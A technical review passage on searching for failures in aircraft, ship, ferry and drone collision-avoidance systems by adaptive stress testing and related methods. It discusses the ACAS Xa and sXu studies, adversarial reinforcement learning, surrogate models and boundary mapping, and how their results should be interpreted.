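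Seeds make the method easy to connect to almost any simulator, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm can't make one turn in a near miss slightly tighter. It can only keep the start of the run and redraw the rest. It also draws every disturbance from the encounter model, so a manoeuvre with a probability of one in 10,000 will probably not appear among 320 openings.

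### Training a network to choose the disturbances

Later studies replaced the tree with a neural network that takes the current state of the encounter and outputs a disturbance. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to higher rewards more likely. A common method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the network can change in one update, so an unlucky batch is less likely to undo earlier progress.

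Such a network can change a disturbance by small amounts and apply what it learned in one encounter to another that starts differently, whereas a tree search has to start again for each encounter. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compared the two methods in a scenario where a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, and it needed fewer simulator runs.

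The search algorithm here is learned, whether or not the system under test is. Its training can settle on one way of causing a collision and miss a more likely one. Koren and colleagues call this weakness local convergence.

### Two aircraft with an ACAS Xa prototype

Lee and colleagues used the tree search on a prototype of ACAS Xa, an optimised-table system. They drew the starting positions of 100 two-aircraft encounters from a correlated encounter model, choosing starts that were likely to lead to an NMAC. Both aircraft carried the system. For each start, the search ran 2,000 iterations of up to 50 simulated seconds and returned the run with the highest reward. In 18 of the 100 encounters, that run contained an NMAC.

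The researchers let the search vary only the pilots' intended manoeuvres, meaning how they would have flown without advice. The sensors had no noise, and both pilots obeyed every advisory, after 5 seconds for the first and 3 seconds for later ones. Once an advisory took effect, the search could still vary the aircraft's turns and speed, but not its vertical motion. The search therefore could not find failures that depend on a bad altitude reading or on a pilot who ignores the advisory.

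Several of the NMACs involved aircraft that crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. Suppose the system sensibly advises a climb when the ownship is 100 feet above the intruder, but the two are converging vertically at 30 feet per second. Their relative altitude changes by 150 feet in the 5 seconds before the pilot responds, so the ownship is 50 feet below the intruder when it begins to climb. The climb is now dangerous because it takes the ownship back through the intruder's altitude.

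In the recorded example, which ended in an NMAC after 36 seconds, the system detected the problem and reversed its advice, but the pilot needed another 3 seconds to respond. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available, and one had changed its vertical speed twice before the first advisory. Most of the failures had several causes like these.

The search also found failure patterns that depend on less ordinary flying. In one encounter, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast. A hard turn can make the system misestimate the time to closest approach. In other runs, a pilot manoeuvred against the advisory during the delay and then complied. The prototype resolved most encounters of this kind, and the failures usually required an aggressive manoeuvre in the wrong direction.

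In some runs, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. The pilot's delay left too little time for any advisory to work. These failures are probably less likely in reality than in the simulator, which left out the effect of traffic alerts. The real equipment first issues a traffic alert, which warns the crew without advising a manoeuvre, and a crew that knows about the other aircraft is less likely to fly into its path. The designers could have made the system advise a manoeuvre earlier in such encounters, but it would then also alert more often in the many encounters where the aircraft stay level and pass safely.

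The 18% find rate does not measure how often the system fails in normal use, because the researchers chose dangerous starting positions and the search then steered both aircraft towards a collision. The rate also depends on how much computation the search uses. *Adaptive Stress Testing* compared tree search with random sampling on the same kind of encounter, giving both equal computing time. Tree search found more NMACs as that time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the times tested.

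For the same reason, the other 82 encounters are not known to be safe. There may be no sequence of manoeuvres that produces an NMAC from those starts, or the search may have needed more iterations to find one. Random sampling finds failures more slowly, but if 10,000 random runs are all safe, a tester can say with about 95% confidence that the failure probability under the model is below roughly 3 in 10,000. An AST search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because the algorithm does not choose its runs at random.

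### Three aircraft and a coordination deadlock

The same researchers also simulated 100 encounters among three aircraft, all equipped with the prototype. The aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards its centre so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search used 1,000 iterations per encounter and found an NMAC in 25 of them. These 25 failures can't be compared fairly with the 18 two-aircraft failures, because the starting positions came from a different model and the search used half as many iterations.

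The most informative failure involved the messages that aircraft exchange to avoid moving the same way. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, which works for two but can produce a contradiction with three. If the pairs agree that A will go above B, B above C, and C above A, each aircraft has instructions to pass above one neighbour and below the other. If A and C had instead agreed that A would go above C, only B would have conflicting instructions. The system would then do what it normally does with three aircraft, keeping B level while A climbed over it and C descended under it.

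In the runs the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. Each was told to follow the same vertical rate, so they kept converging horizontally without gaining vertical separation. One of these runs reached an NMAC after 38 seconds. Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a coordination deadlock. The ACAS X developers recognised it when they saw the results, and both they and the TCAS developers were already working on it. The search had therefore found a known design flaw without any information about coordination. The failure also doesn't require violent flying, because the danger comes from the advice the pilots follow.

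Other three-aircraft failures are less informative about the system. In one, an aircraft had one intruder below it and another descending from above. The system advised it to cross the altitude of one of them instead of staying between them, and an NMAC followed after 39 seconds. Lee and colleagues call this a somewhat unfair test because the system would probably have had to act much earlier to prevent the NMAC.

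### What the path densities mean

The studies report a probability density for each failure, $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the altitude crossing and $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$ for the deadlock. Each value is the density of one exact sequence of disturbances, so the tiny value for the altitude crossing does not mean that this failure will never happen. Any exact sequence is extremely improbable, and a perfectly safe encounter can have a tiny density too. Similarly, any particular sequence of 50 coin tosses has a probability of less than $10^{-15}$.

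The probability of a failure includes the probability of all the slightly different sequences that also lead to it, such as the same turn made half a degree per second faster. A narrow peak with high density can contribute less total probability than a broad region with lower density.

A density also depends on the units. If a modeller expresses one aircraft's vertical speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second, its density is divided by 60 at every step. Over 36 steps, the product of the densities shrinks by a factor of about $10^{64}$, although the encounter is the same. Runs of equal length keep the same ranking by likelihood, but the ranking of two runs that reach an NMAC after different numbers of steps can reverse.

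Lee and colleagues use the density only as a relative measure, which works only between similar runs. The deadlock's density is about $10^{11}$ times that of the altitude crossing, but the deadlock isn't necessarily the more common failure, because the quantity the search maximises covers only the disturbances after the encounter starts and leaves out how rarely three aircraft converge on one point.

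### Small drones with ACAS sXu

Lipkis and colleagues used PPO to test the prototype of ACAS sXu, the optimised-table system for small drones. They varied the drones' dynamics and the coordination between them, and reported that PPO performed significantly better than the earlier tree search. They used AST because random testing of a system this safe usually needs an expert to suggest where it is likely to fail, while independent testers are supposed to find problems that the experts have not foreseen. This reason applies to learned systems generally.

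*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) gives more detail about a test of the same system. The search controlled each drone's turn rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration. The simulated drones were simple multirotors that could accelerate at up to 0.5 g and began to follow an advisory after one second. A failure was a violation of the small-drone NMAC volume of 50 by 15 feet. The trained network had a failure elicitation rate of 97%, which presumably means that 97% of its runs ended in a failure.

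That figure is far above the 18% for the airliner prototype, but it does not mean that sXu is the worse system, because the aircraft, the definition of failure and the search method all differed. The 18% seems to be the share of starting positions from which a tree search found an NMAC, while the sXu figure seems to be the share of runs in which a trained network caused one. The simulated drones followed vertical advisories at a quarter to a third of gravity, although they were capable of half. If the search could use the full half, it could push one drone towards danger harder than the other would climb or descend to escape. A high elicitation rate mainly shows that the network has learned to cause failures reliably, which is useful for collecting examples to study.

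Lipkis and Agogino plot an example labelled a freeze failure, but its caption gives a closest approach of 182.9 feet horizontally and 2.45 feet vertically, which would not be a failure under the 50-foot definition.

A network trained to find the single most likely failure may return many versions of the same one. The two researchers' later paper, *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), instead samples a variety of failures, using the trained network as a guide. NASA has released its AST software, AdaStress, as open source, so other testers can connect it to their own simulators.

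### Systems trained by reinforcement learning

Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning are also starting to be used in aircraft projects. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, came out of Turkish Aerospace's concept projects for its Hurjet jet trainer, although the system it describes avoids terrain, not other aircraft.

Some tests of learned traffic-avoidance systems increase the difficulty without searching for failures. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a stress test that places a fixed number of aircraft at random in a ring between 2,000 and 4,000 metres from its centre. It also varies the rate at which aircraft take off. At 40 flights per square kilometre per hour, the paper's best system had about 5 near mid-air collisions per 1,000 flight hours,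 compared with 58 without any system. When traffic rose by half, to 60 flights, the system's rate more than tripled to about 17, compared with 86 without any system. These tests show the traffic levels at which overall performance deteriorates, but they can miss a rare and specific weakness because the aircraft positions are random.

Guo, Brittain and Wei, in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, searched for failures in a neural-network policy that adjusts airliners' speeds to keep them well apart on their routes. The policy acts earlier than a collision-avoidance system. In each simulated run, 30 aircraft entered a sector with two routes and one intersection, one every four to six minutes. The policy controlled most of them, while an adversary network trained with PPO controlled one, two or five others and could make them slow down, speed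 up or hold their speed. Training rewarded the adversary for getting close to other aircraft, with the full reward at less than three nautical miles.

The researchers counted how many aircraft came into conflict with another in each run, averaged the counts over 200 runs, and repeated the test with adversaries that changed speed at random.

| Aircraft controlled by the adversary | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
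|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

Training the adversaries raised the number of conflicts a great deal when there were one or two of them but hardly at all when there were five, apparently because five aircraft changing speed at random already disrupt this small sector so much. Training helped again when some of the other aircraft lost communication and held their speed. In 11 of 12 such combinations, trained adversaries caused more conflicts than random ones. With five adversaries and two aircraft without communication, the trained adversaries caused an average of 10.58 conflicts and the random ones 6.44.

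The reward in these tests has no term for probability, so the search is for any failure rather than the most likely one, and nothing discourages the adversary from flying in ways that no real pilot would. At least nine-tenths of the failures in the table were conflicts involving an aircraft the adversary controlled. This suggests that the adversary mostly flew into the path of other aircraft and only rarely provoked two aircraft under the learned system into a conflict.

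Many of these conflicts may also have been unavoidable. The learned system can only change speeds, every aircraft has to stay on its route, and decisions come 12 seconds apart, long enough for an aircraft at 300 knots to cover a nautical mile. Guo and colleagues do not identify which conflicts a better policy could have prevented.

They also removed the adversaries and let the learned system control all 30 aircraft, which makes the resulting failures harder to attribute to hostile flying. This time the search varied the minimum and maximum speeds available to the aircraft, which stayed fixed during each run. It fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to pick the next pair of speeds. In the worst setting it found, an average of 5.40 aircraft per run came into conflict, compared with 2.60 in the worst setting found by random choice. An unfavourable speed range thus put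 as many aircraft into conflict as five hostile aircraft did.

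## Searching for failures of ships and small drones

Researchers have extended adaptive stress testing (AST) from aircraft to ships, whose encounters last much longer. In the ship tests of Sitorus and colleagues, the vessels are due to meet 40 to 60 minutes after the start. A search that chose a new disturbance every second, as in the airliner tests, would need at least 2,400 choices for each ship, compared with at most 50 for an aircraft encounter.

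The collision regulations also give two crossing power-driven ships different duties. The ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear, and the second ship must hold its course and speed unless the first fails to act. An intruder that keeps turning towards the ownship performs neither duty. If it is fast enough, it can hit the ownship whichever avoidance system the ownship uses, with few exceptions, so testers learn little about the system from the collision.

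A computer must also judge every run in a search, which is hard when many of the rules give no numbers. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) point out that the rules are deliberately flexible to fit a wide range of situations. The researchers expect human testers to keep spot-checking the computer's judgements. Searches on ships have mostly looked for collisions, which a computer can recognise, and left people to decide who was at fault.

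### A passenger ferry in Trondheim

In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the navigation software of milliAmpere 2, a small electric ferry. In a three-week trial in 2022, the ferry carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway. Its planner, which is not learned, keeps the ferry on a fixed path and changes only the speed, using a standard shortest-path algorithm to find a speed profile that avoids other vessels. The ferry's top speed is 1.2 metres per second, and the planner updates its traffic information every four seconds.

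In each simulated second, the search set a speed and heading for one or two other vessels and added errors to the planner's estimates of their positions. A run failed if the ferry entered a diamond-shaped zone that reached 32.5 metres ahead of another vessel and 22.5 metres to each side. The zone allows for the size of both vessels plus a safety margin, so some runs counted as collisions would not involve contact.

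In most of the first failures, another vessel rammed the stationary ferry. The researchers compared these cases to kamikaze attacks and changed the definition so that a collision counted only if the ferry was moving. This removed the least useful cases, but movement is a crude test of responsibility. In one of the remaining failures, the other vessel turned from nearly due west to nearly due south, towards the ferry, seven seconds before the collision. Even at top speed, the ferry could have covered only 8.4 metres in that time. The new definition also excludes collisions caused by a planner wrongly stopping the ferry in another vessel's way.

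Another failure is more useful to an engineer because it points to a delay the designers can change. The ferry was between two vessels and planned to pass behind one of them, using an update at 52 seconds. That vessel was turning sharply and closed the gap, and the collision happened at 55.6 seconds, just before the next update. Few skippers would turn like that, but the run shows that the planner may be working with information almost four seconds old.

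Vatle and colleagues also measured how many fewer failures a search finds without access to the simulator's internal state. In one version, the search used every vessel's position and heading and chose the disturbances directly. In the other, it supplied only random seeds, as in the ACAS Xa tests, and received the probability of each step, the miss distance and whether a failure had occurred. The first version found 4,493 failures in 50,000 runs (9.0%) and the second found 4,035 (8.1%), about a tenth fewer. That is a small loss if it means the tester doesn't have to learn how someone else's simulator works. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the ferry would fail in service.

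### Steering ships by waypoints

An earlier ferry study let the search set the other vessel's accelerations at fixed intervals. Sitorus and colleagues criticise this approach because it can produce jerky paths and ships that pursue the ownship continuously. Their search sets waypoints instead. Each intruder starts on a straight route, and after 250 seconds the search begins to insert intermediate waypoints. It defines each waypoint by a distance and an angle of up to 30 degrees, and the intruder's autopilot steers for it. The search can add another waypoint only when the intruder comes within 300 metres of the current one. Each intruder gets at most five new waypoints, and the limits on angle and distance keep it moving towards its destination.

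An earlier version of the method controlled one intruder and found near-collisions but no collisions. The new version controls two, against an ownship whose avoidance system is not learned. That system uses the closest point of approach, a standard measure at sea. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the position of one ship relative to the other and $\mathbf{v}$ is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest and their distance at that moment are

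$$t_{\text{CPA}} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}}, \qquad D_{\text{CPA}} = \lVert \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,t_{\text{CPA}} \rVert$$

For example, an intruder 3,000 metres ahead and 200 metres to one side, closing parallel to the ownship's track at 6 metres per second, will be closest in 500 seconds, at a distance of 200 metres. The system treats an intruder as a threat if it predicts that the intruder will come too close, too soon. It then halves the throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. If both intruders are threats, it responds only to the one with the higher risk score until its next assessment, so a turn away from one can take the ownship into the path of the other. The researchers knew about this weakness before they started.

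The simulator is a co-simulation, in which separate models of the engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts run side by side and exchange only their inputs and outputs. The search has no access to the models' internal states, so two situations that look the same from outside may develop differently. Sitorus and colleagues therefore used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. They trained it with a recurrent version of PPO, the method used in the sXu tests. The network always produces instructions for both intruders, but often only one has reached its waypoint. One of the network's inputs therefore indicates which instructions will take effect.

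### A reward for smooth interception

Like the usual AST reward, this one bases its penalty for a run that ends without a failure on distance. For two intruders, Vatle and colleagues averaged the distances, so one vessel at 20 metres and another at 380 scored the same as two vessels at 200, although the first situation is much closer to a collision. Sitorus and colleagues average the logarithms of the distances beyond the collision limit. The same two situations then score about −4.5 and −5.3 before scaling, which steers the search towards the first.

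The larger change is in the reward for each step along the way. While an interception is possible, the reward for one intruder simplifies to

$$R = -\frac{c}{5}\,C_1\left(\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^2 + \frac{6-c}{5}\,C_2\,e^{-|\delta|/\kappa}$$

Here $c$ is the number of waypoints chosen so far, $\Delta$ is the change from the previous angle to the new one, and $\delta$ is the difference between the new angle and the one that would intercept the ownship. $C_1$, $C_2$ and $\kappa$ are constants. The first term penalises abrupt turns, and the second rewards aiming at the ownship. At the first waypoint, the smoothness term has a weight of 0.2 and the interception term a weight of 1. These weights have swapped by the fifth waypoint, which encourages the intruder to take up a collision course early and discourages it from swerving late.

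In ordinary AST, the corresponding term is the logarithm of a probability from an encounter model. The smoothness term also comes from a bell curve, but the researchers chose the curve rather than fitting it to ship traffic. The search therefore finds smooth collisions, which are not necessarily the most likely ones. The intruders also have no avoidance systems, and the reward does not penalise them for breaking the collision regulations, so five gentle turns towards the ownship can still amount to a chase.

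### Sixty-eight collisions in a hundred cases

Sitorus and colleagues trained the search on 100 traffic cases, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, from a generator developed by DNV, the Norwegian ship-classification company. In the first training run, the recurrent network caused the ownship to collide in 68 of the 100 cases, compared with 58 for ordinary PPO and 54 for soft actor-critic, a method that reuses old experience and encourages varied choices. The ranking was less clear in four more training runs of each method.

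| Training method | Average collisions in 100 cases | Range over five runs | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with memory | 66.8 | 64–69 | 5.4 days |
| PPO without memory | 65.2 | 58–71 | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8 | 43–57 | 7.1 days |

Memory made the results more consistent but hardly raised the average, possibly because the search could already observe information such as the ownship's position, its speed and the commands from its avoidance system.

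Soft actor-critic performed worse overall, but it caused a collision in one case where both versions of PPO failed. In that case the ownship was much faster than either intruder, and an intruder could reach it only by approaching at a large interception angle and then turning sharply. In two other cases no method succeeded, because the intruders were too slow, too far away or on routes that could not meet the ownship's. As with the airliner prototype, a case without a collision is therefore weak evidence of safety.

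The 68 collisions are hard to interpret for other reasons. The researchers did not run the same cases with intruders that held their straight routes, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the search caused. Guo and colleagues' comparison with random adversaries, in their test of airliner separation, shows how much difference such a baseline can make. The score also comes from the cases used for training, so it does not show how well the search would do on new ones. Finally, the study does not classify the collisions by which ship had the duty to keep clear, so some may not have been the ownship's fault.

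### Moving the trained search to another system

Sitorus and colleagues then replaced the avoidance system with an otherwise identical one that turned to port instead of starboard. The trained search now caused 19 collisions instead of 68, because it had learned where the ownship would be after a starboard turn.

The researchers trained the search for another 10 million decisions, using one of the two systems at random in each run, and it then reached 55 collisions in 100 cases with either system. A tester who compared the systems using the search without this extra training would wrongly conclude that the port-turning one was more than three times as safe.

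The drop from 68 to 19 matters more for learned systems than for this one, where the change was a single, known reversal in a simple rule. Retraining a neural network can change its response in many situations, and no one may know which. A low collision count from an old search could then mean either that the new policy is safer or that the search was not trained against it. Continuing to train the old search is no substitute for running a new one either. Another 4 million decisions against the original system raised the search's score only from 68 to 70.

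### Small drones among obstacles

Drone researchers have a shared benchmark in the UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) Testing Competition, which began in 2024. Entrants submit programs that generate tests for PX4-Avoidance, the hand-written system that Khatiri and colleagues also studied. Each test places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres, and the drone flies a given route through it. The boxes may not overlap or extend beyond the area. Unlike the ships, they do not move, so the whole test is fixed before take-off and the search cannot steer obstacles toward the drone during the flight.

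Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, describe the scoring. The organisers simulate each selected test three times, because runs vary. A run earns 5 points if the drone passes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, 2 points if it passes within 1 metre, 1 point if it passes within 1.5 metres, and nothing otherwise. The score of a test is

$$\text{score} = \frac{10 \times \text{average points}}{(\text{number of obstacles})^2 \times \text{flight time in minutes}}$$

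Suppose a drone passes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle in all three runs of a four-minute flight. The test scores 50/(4 × 4) = 3.1 with two obstacles and 50/(9 × 4) = 1.4 with three. The formula gives higher scores to simpler tests, which are easier for an engineer to understand. It also gives points for near misses.

Scoring closeness alone would encourage entrants to submit one good test many times with tiny changes. The organisers therefore score diversity too, and they raised its share of the overall ranking from 25% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, when it was split equally between the diversity of the obstacle layouts and that of the flight paths. Closeness made up the rest of the ranking in both years.

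Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, describe a generator that by their account won both competitions held in 2025. It relies on a hand-designed, two-box trap. The first box lies at a slant across the route, with a third of its length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The planner favours headings close to the direction of the goal, so the drone follows the shorter part. After rounding the end, it turns back towards the goal and meets the second box, which is at right angles to the first and 1.75 times as long. The drone has to follow an S-shaped path between the boxes.

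The generator randomly varies the trap's size, angle and position and tries each layout in a simplified simulator. This simulator runs the drone's real planner but replaces the flight physics with a few rules about speed and turning, which makes it about ten times faster. Only the layouts that look dangerous go to the full simulator, where one flight can take several minutes.

### Reusing one route for all the others

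Shrinah and colleagues (2026) replace the simplified simulator with a surrogate model, a statistical model that is fitted to past test results and takes little compute to run. Their surrogate is a small neural network that takes ten numbers for the position, size and rotation of two boxes and predicts how close the drone will come to them. They trained it on data from 2,716 random layouts around a single straight route.

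To use the model on another route, the method rotates and shifts one leg of that route until it lies on the straight route. A box 10 metres along the leg and 3 metres to its left stays 10 metres along and 3 metres to the left, so the model can process it like the cases it was trained on. The method generates random layouts, keeps those with the smallest predicted clearances, and then swaps some of them for more varied ones that the model still predicts to be dangerous. Finally, it moves the chosen layouts back to the original route and simulates them in full.

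On three competition routes, the surrogate method brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box in 375 of 900 simulations (42%). The random generator that produced its training data did so in 265 of 2,716 (about 10%). At that rate, the random generator would need about 3,840 simulations to find 375 such tests. The surrogate method used 3,616, including the 2,716 for training, so it saved few simulations on these three routes. The saving grows with each further route because the model needs no new training.

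The symmetry is also imperfect. The model's typical error was 0.50 metres on layouts around the straight route, 0.71 metres on a route that crosses the obstacle area once, and 1.35 and 1.46 metres on routes that cross it two and three times. The last two errors are nearly as large as the 1.5-metre limit that the model is supposed to predict. Shrinah and colleagues attribute them to the other legs of the route, where the drone may meet the same boxes again.

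They rescored past entries and compared them with their own method. Their method would have come first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules. Under the 2026 rules, it had the most varied obstacle layouts on all three routes but ranked only third or fourth out of four for the variety of flight paths. A rival generator, TLQD, had far more varied flight paths but only 21 confirmed close passes, compared with 58 for their method. Different-looking layouts can make the drone fly much the same path, so a long list of failures may describe only one weakness.

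### When the policy itself is learned

The ferry planner, the ship's avoidance system and PX4-Avoidance are all hand-written, although some of the searches for failures used neural networks. Much of the method would carry over to learned policies, because waypoint steering, rewards for smooth turns and the scoring of close passes require only a system that accepts observations and returns manoeuvres.

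The engineers' prior knowledge would carry over less well to a trained network. Sitorus and colleagues could explain many collisions because they knew that their system handled one intruder at a time, and Shrinah and Eder designed their trap around a preference written into the planner. A trained network has no explicit rules of this kind for engineers to read in its code. Symmetry is also less dependable, because a planner that works from relative distances should respond the same way when the whole scene rotates, but a network trained on camera images may respond to a change in the light or background.

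*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) searches for encounters in which a learned ship policy fails, then uses them for further training. It searches with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidate encounters and shifts its sampling towards the most promising ones. The paper distinguishes real compliance with the collision regulations from vacuous compliance, in which a ship obeys a rule only because the situation it covers never arises. Without that distinction, a policy could score well on encounters that required no action. In sample encounters, the policy trained with the search made larger evasive manoeuvres than the ordinary policy, particularly when crossing and overtaking. This suggests that the ordinary policy left itself less room, but it doesn't show how often either policy fails.

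Most of the evidence on learned drone policies comes from ordinary trials, which have revealed plenty of failures without a search. The policy in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was trained only among stationary obstacles, and it succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated trials among dense moving ones. It also completed all ten real flights against an obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second. Those flights were a much easier test, and ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

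*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports tests of one network on a real drone in three indoor courses. The drone reached the goal without touching anything in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. Courses with mostly poles caused few problems, while plants, screens and towers of blocks were harder. Both crashes on the densest course happened in cluttered pockets, and the policy had failed in the same way in simulated rooms. This agreement is encouraging for searching for failures in simulation, although it rests on very few flights.

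Changes to the drone itself can also cause failures. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two learned policies in 35 combinations of obstacle density and drone scale, where a larger scale means proportionally more weight and thrust. The success rate of the older policy, MAVRL, fell rapidly as the scale moved away from the one used in training. The newer policy did not show this rapid drop and did better than MAVRL in 26 of the 35 combinations. A search that moved only the obstacles, as the competition does, would have missed MAVRL's sensitivity to scale.

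In *SIGN* (2025), a learned navigation policy works with a second network that predicts the probability of a collision. If the predicted probability reaches 0.5, the system corrects the drone's manoeuvre until the probability falls below that value. In simulated flights among poles, failures came mainly from inaccurate predictions that delayed avoidance. A search could target this weakness by looking for pole positions where the predicted probability stays low while the drone is heading for a pole.

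Some failures of a learned system come from its sensors rather than its policy. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2025), in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors*, trained a policy for a drone that measures distance only ahead, to the left and to the right. It flies at constant speed and can only turn. In heavily congested simulations, it succeeded 94% of the time in small areas and 83% in large ones. The drone cannot detect an obstacle between two of its narrow beams, so it can weave from side to side to scan a wider area. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar also assume that nothing approaches from behind. A search that could place obstacles anywhere would probably exploit both gaps, so the tester would have to restrict it to obstacles the sensors could detect to learn anything about the policy.

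## Locating the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions

A search for failures returns individual runs, such as one in which a drone hits a box or two airliners cross in altitude. Engineers also need to know the range of conditions that produces each failure. An NMAC after detection at 2,000 metres might be one of many that occur when detection happens at less than 2,500 metres, or it might depend on an unusual combination of conditions and disappear at 2,050. Testers find out by running more tests under similar conditions and marking where the outcome changes.

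### Halving the interval

With a single variable, the quickest method is bisection. Suppose an encounter ends in an NMAC if the ownship detects the intruder at 904 metres and ends safely if it detects the intruder at 5,000 metres. The threshold lies somewhere in this interval of 4,096 metres. The tester runs the midpoint, 2,952 metres, and keeps the half whose two ends have different outcomes. Each run halves the interval, so ten runs shrink it to 4 metres. Reducing an interval of width $W$ to a width $\varepsilon$ takes

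$$n = \log_2\frac{W}{\varepsilon}$$

runs, which means that ten times the precision costs only three or four more.

Bisection works only if the outcome changes once over the interval. Suppose the policy fails below 1,500 metres and also between 3,600 and 3,700 metres, where it starts a left turn and then switches to a right turn. The first run, at 2,952 metres, is safe, so bisection discards everything above it. The other nine runs close in on 1,500 metres, and the tester misses the second failure region. To be sure of hitting a region 100 metres wide, the tester would need runs no more than 100 metres apart, or about 40 over the whole interval. Learned policies may well have such regions, because no written rule requires their choices at neighbouring ranges to agree. Only an exhaustive analysis of the policy can rule out failure regions narrower than the spacing between runs.

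Bisection takes more runs when outcomes vary randomly, because the tester has to estimate the failure probability at every midpoint and compare it with an acceptable level, say 10%. A few dozen runs are enough to show that a true probability of 50% is too high. For a true probability of 12%, it takes about 1,000 runs to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. The midpoints get closer to the threshold as bisection proceeds, so the later ones need the most runs. If the tester misjudges an early midpoint, the search also stays in the wrong half from then on.

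The result also holds only at the values the tester fixed for the other variables. In the earlier head-on climb example, with detection at 7,000 feet, raising the closing speed from 500 to 700 feet per second lowers the limit on pilot delay from 7.5 seconds to 3.8.

### Testing combinations on a grid

The obvious way to map several variables together is to test every combination of a few levels of each. Six variables with ten levels each make a million combinations. At ten seconds per run, testing each combination once would take 116 days, and testing each ten times would take more than three years.

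Testers can use fewer points if they spread them more efficiently. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* generates candidate encounters with Sobol sequences, which cover a space evenly without lining the points up in rows, and then picks out the hazardous ones with predefined rules. A thousand Sobol points include a thousand different values of every variable, while a grid of a thousand points in three variables includes only ten values of each. But in six variables, a thousand points are still about as sparse as a grid with three values of each variable.

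Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned driving controller on a complete grid of conditions. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Researchers study such manoeuvres as a last resort when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The simulations included no obstacle, so they tested how well the car completes the manoeuvre, not whether it avoids an obstacle. The controller accelerates in reverse until it reaches a set speed, steers until the car has turned through a set angle, and then counter-steers. Its developers tuned this schedule through repeated simulated trials on dry asphalt from one starting state.

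A trial passed if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had almost stopped rotating and sliding when the controller handed back control. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the grid and $A(p)$ is 1 when the trial at point $p$ passes and 0 when it does not, the failure region and its boundary are

$$\mathcal{F} = \{p \in \mathcal{G} : A(p) = 0\}$$

$$\partial\mathcal{F} = \{p \in \mathcal{G} : A(p) = 1 \text{ and } A(p') = 0 \text{ for some neighbour } p'\}$$

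A neighbour differs by one level in one variable. The boundary therefore consists of the safe points that are one step from a failure.

The grid had 1,152 points: four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds, three steering angles, day or night, and three lengths of driving afterwards. The last two should not affect the manoeuvre, and they did not, so the grid amounts to 192 different physical conditions with six trials each. Only 195 trials passed (16.9%), compared with a reported success rate of 90.11% under the development conditions. The published percentages for each pair of settings give the following totals by speed:

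| Reverse speed at which steering starts | Trials passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 42 of 288 | 14.6% |
| 10 m/s | 139 of 288 | 48.3% |
| 14 m/s | 12 of 288 | 4.2% |
| 18 m/s | 2 of 288 | 0.7% |

Speed and steering angle interact, which testing each setting separately would not have shown. At 10 metres per second, the car passed some trials at each of the three angles, but at 6 metres per second it passed only at the smallest.

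Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of the fall from 90% to 17% to conditions that the developers never varied. This is only partly fair, because speed and angle are settings in the controller's own schedule and the grid deliberately includes bad ones. With the best pair of speed and angle settings, 54 of 96 trials passed. No trial passed if it began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those trials, the pass rate for the best pair was 54 of 72, or 75%. Fog had the lowest pass rate, 4.9%, but the effect of weather is also hard to interpret because the car in the fog trials was already rolling when the manoeuvre began.

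The boundary also depends on how strictly the tester defines success. Under the simulator's built-in score, any final heading within 25 degrees of the target counted as a success, even if the car reached it by coasting after the manoeuvre. The best pair by that score was a speed of 18 metres per second with the largest angle, which succeeded in 54.2% of trials. Under the stricter test, the same pair failed all 96 trials.

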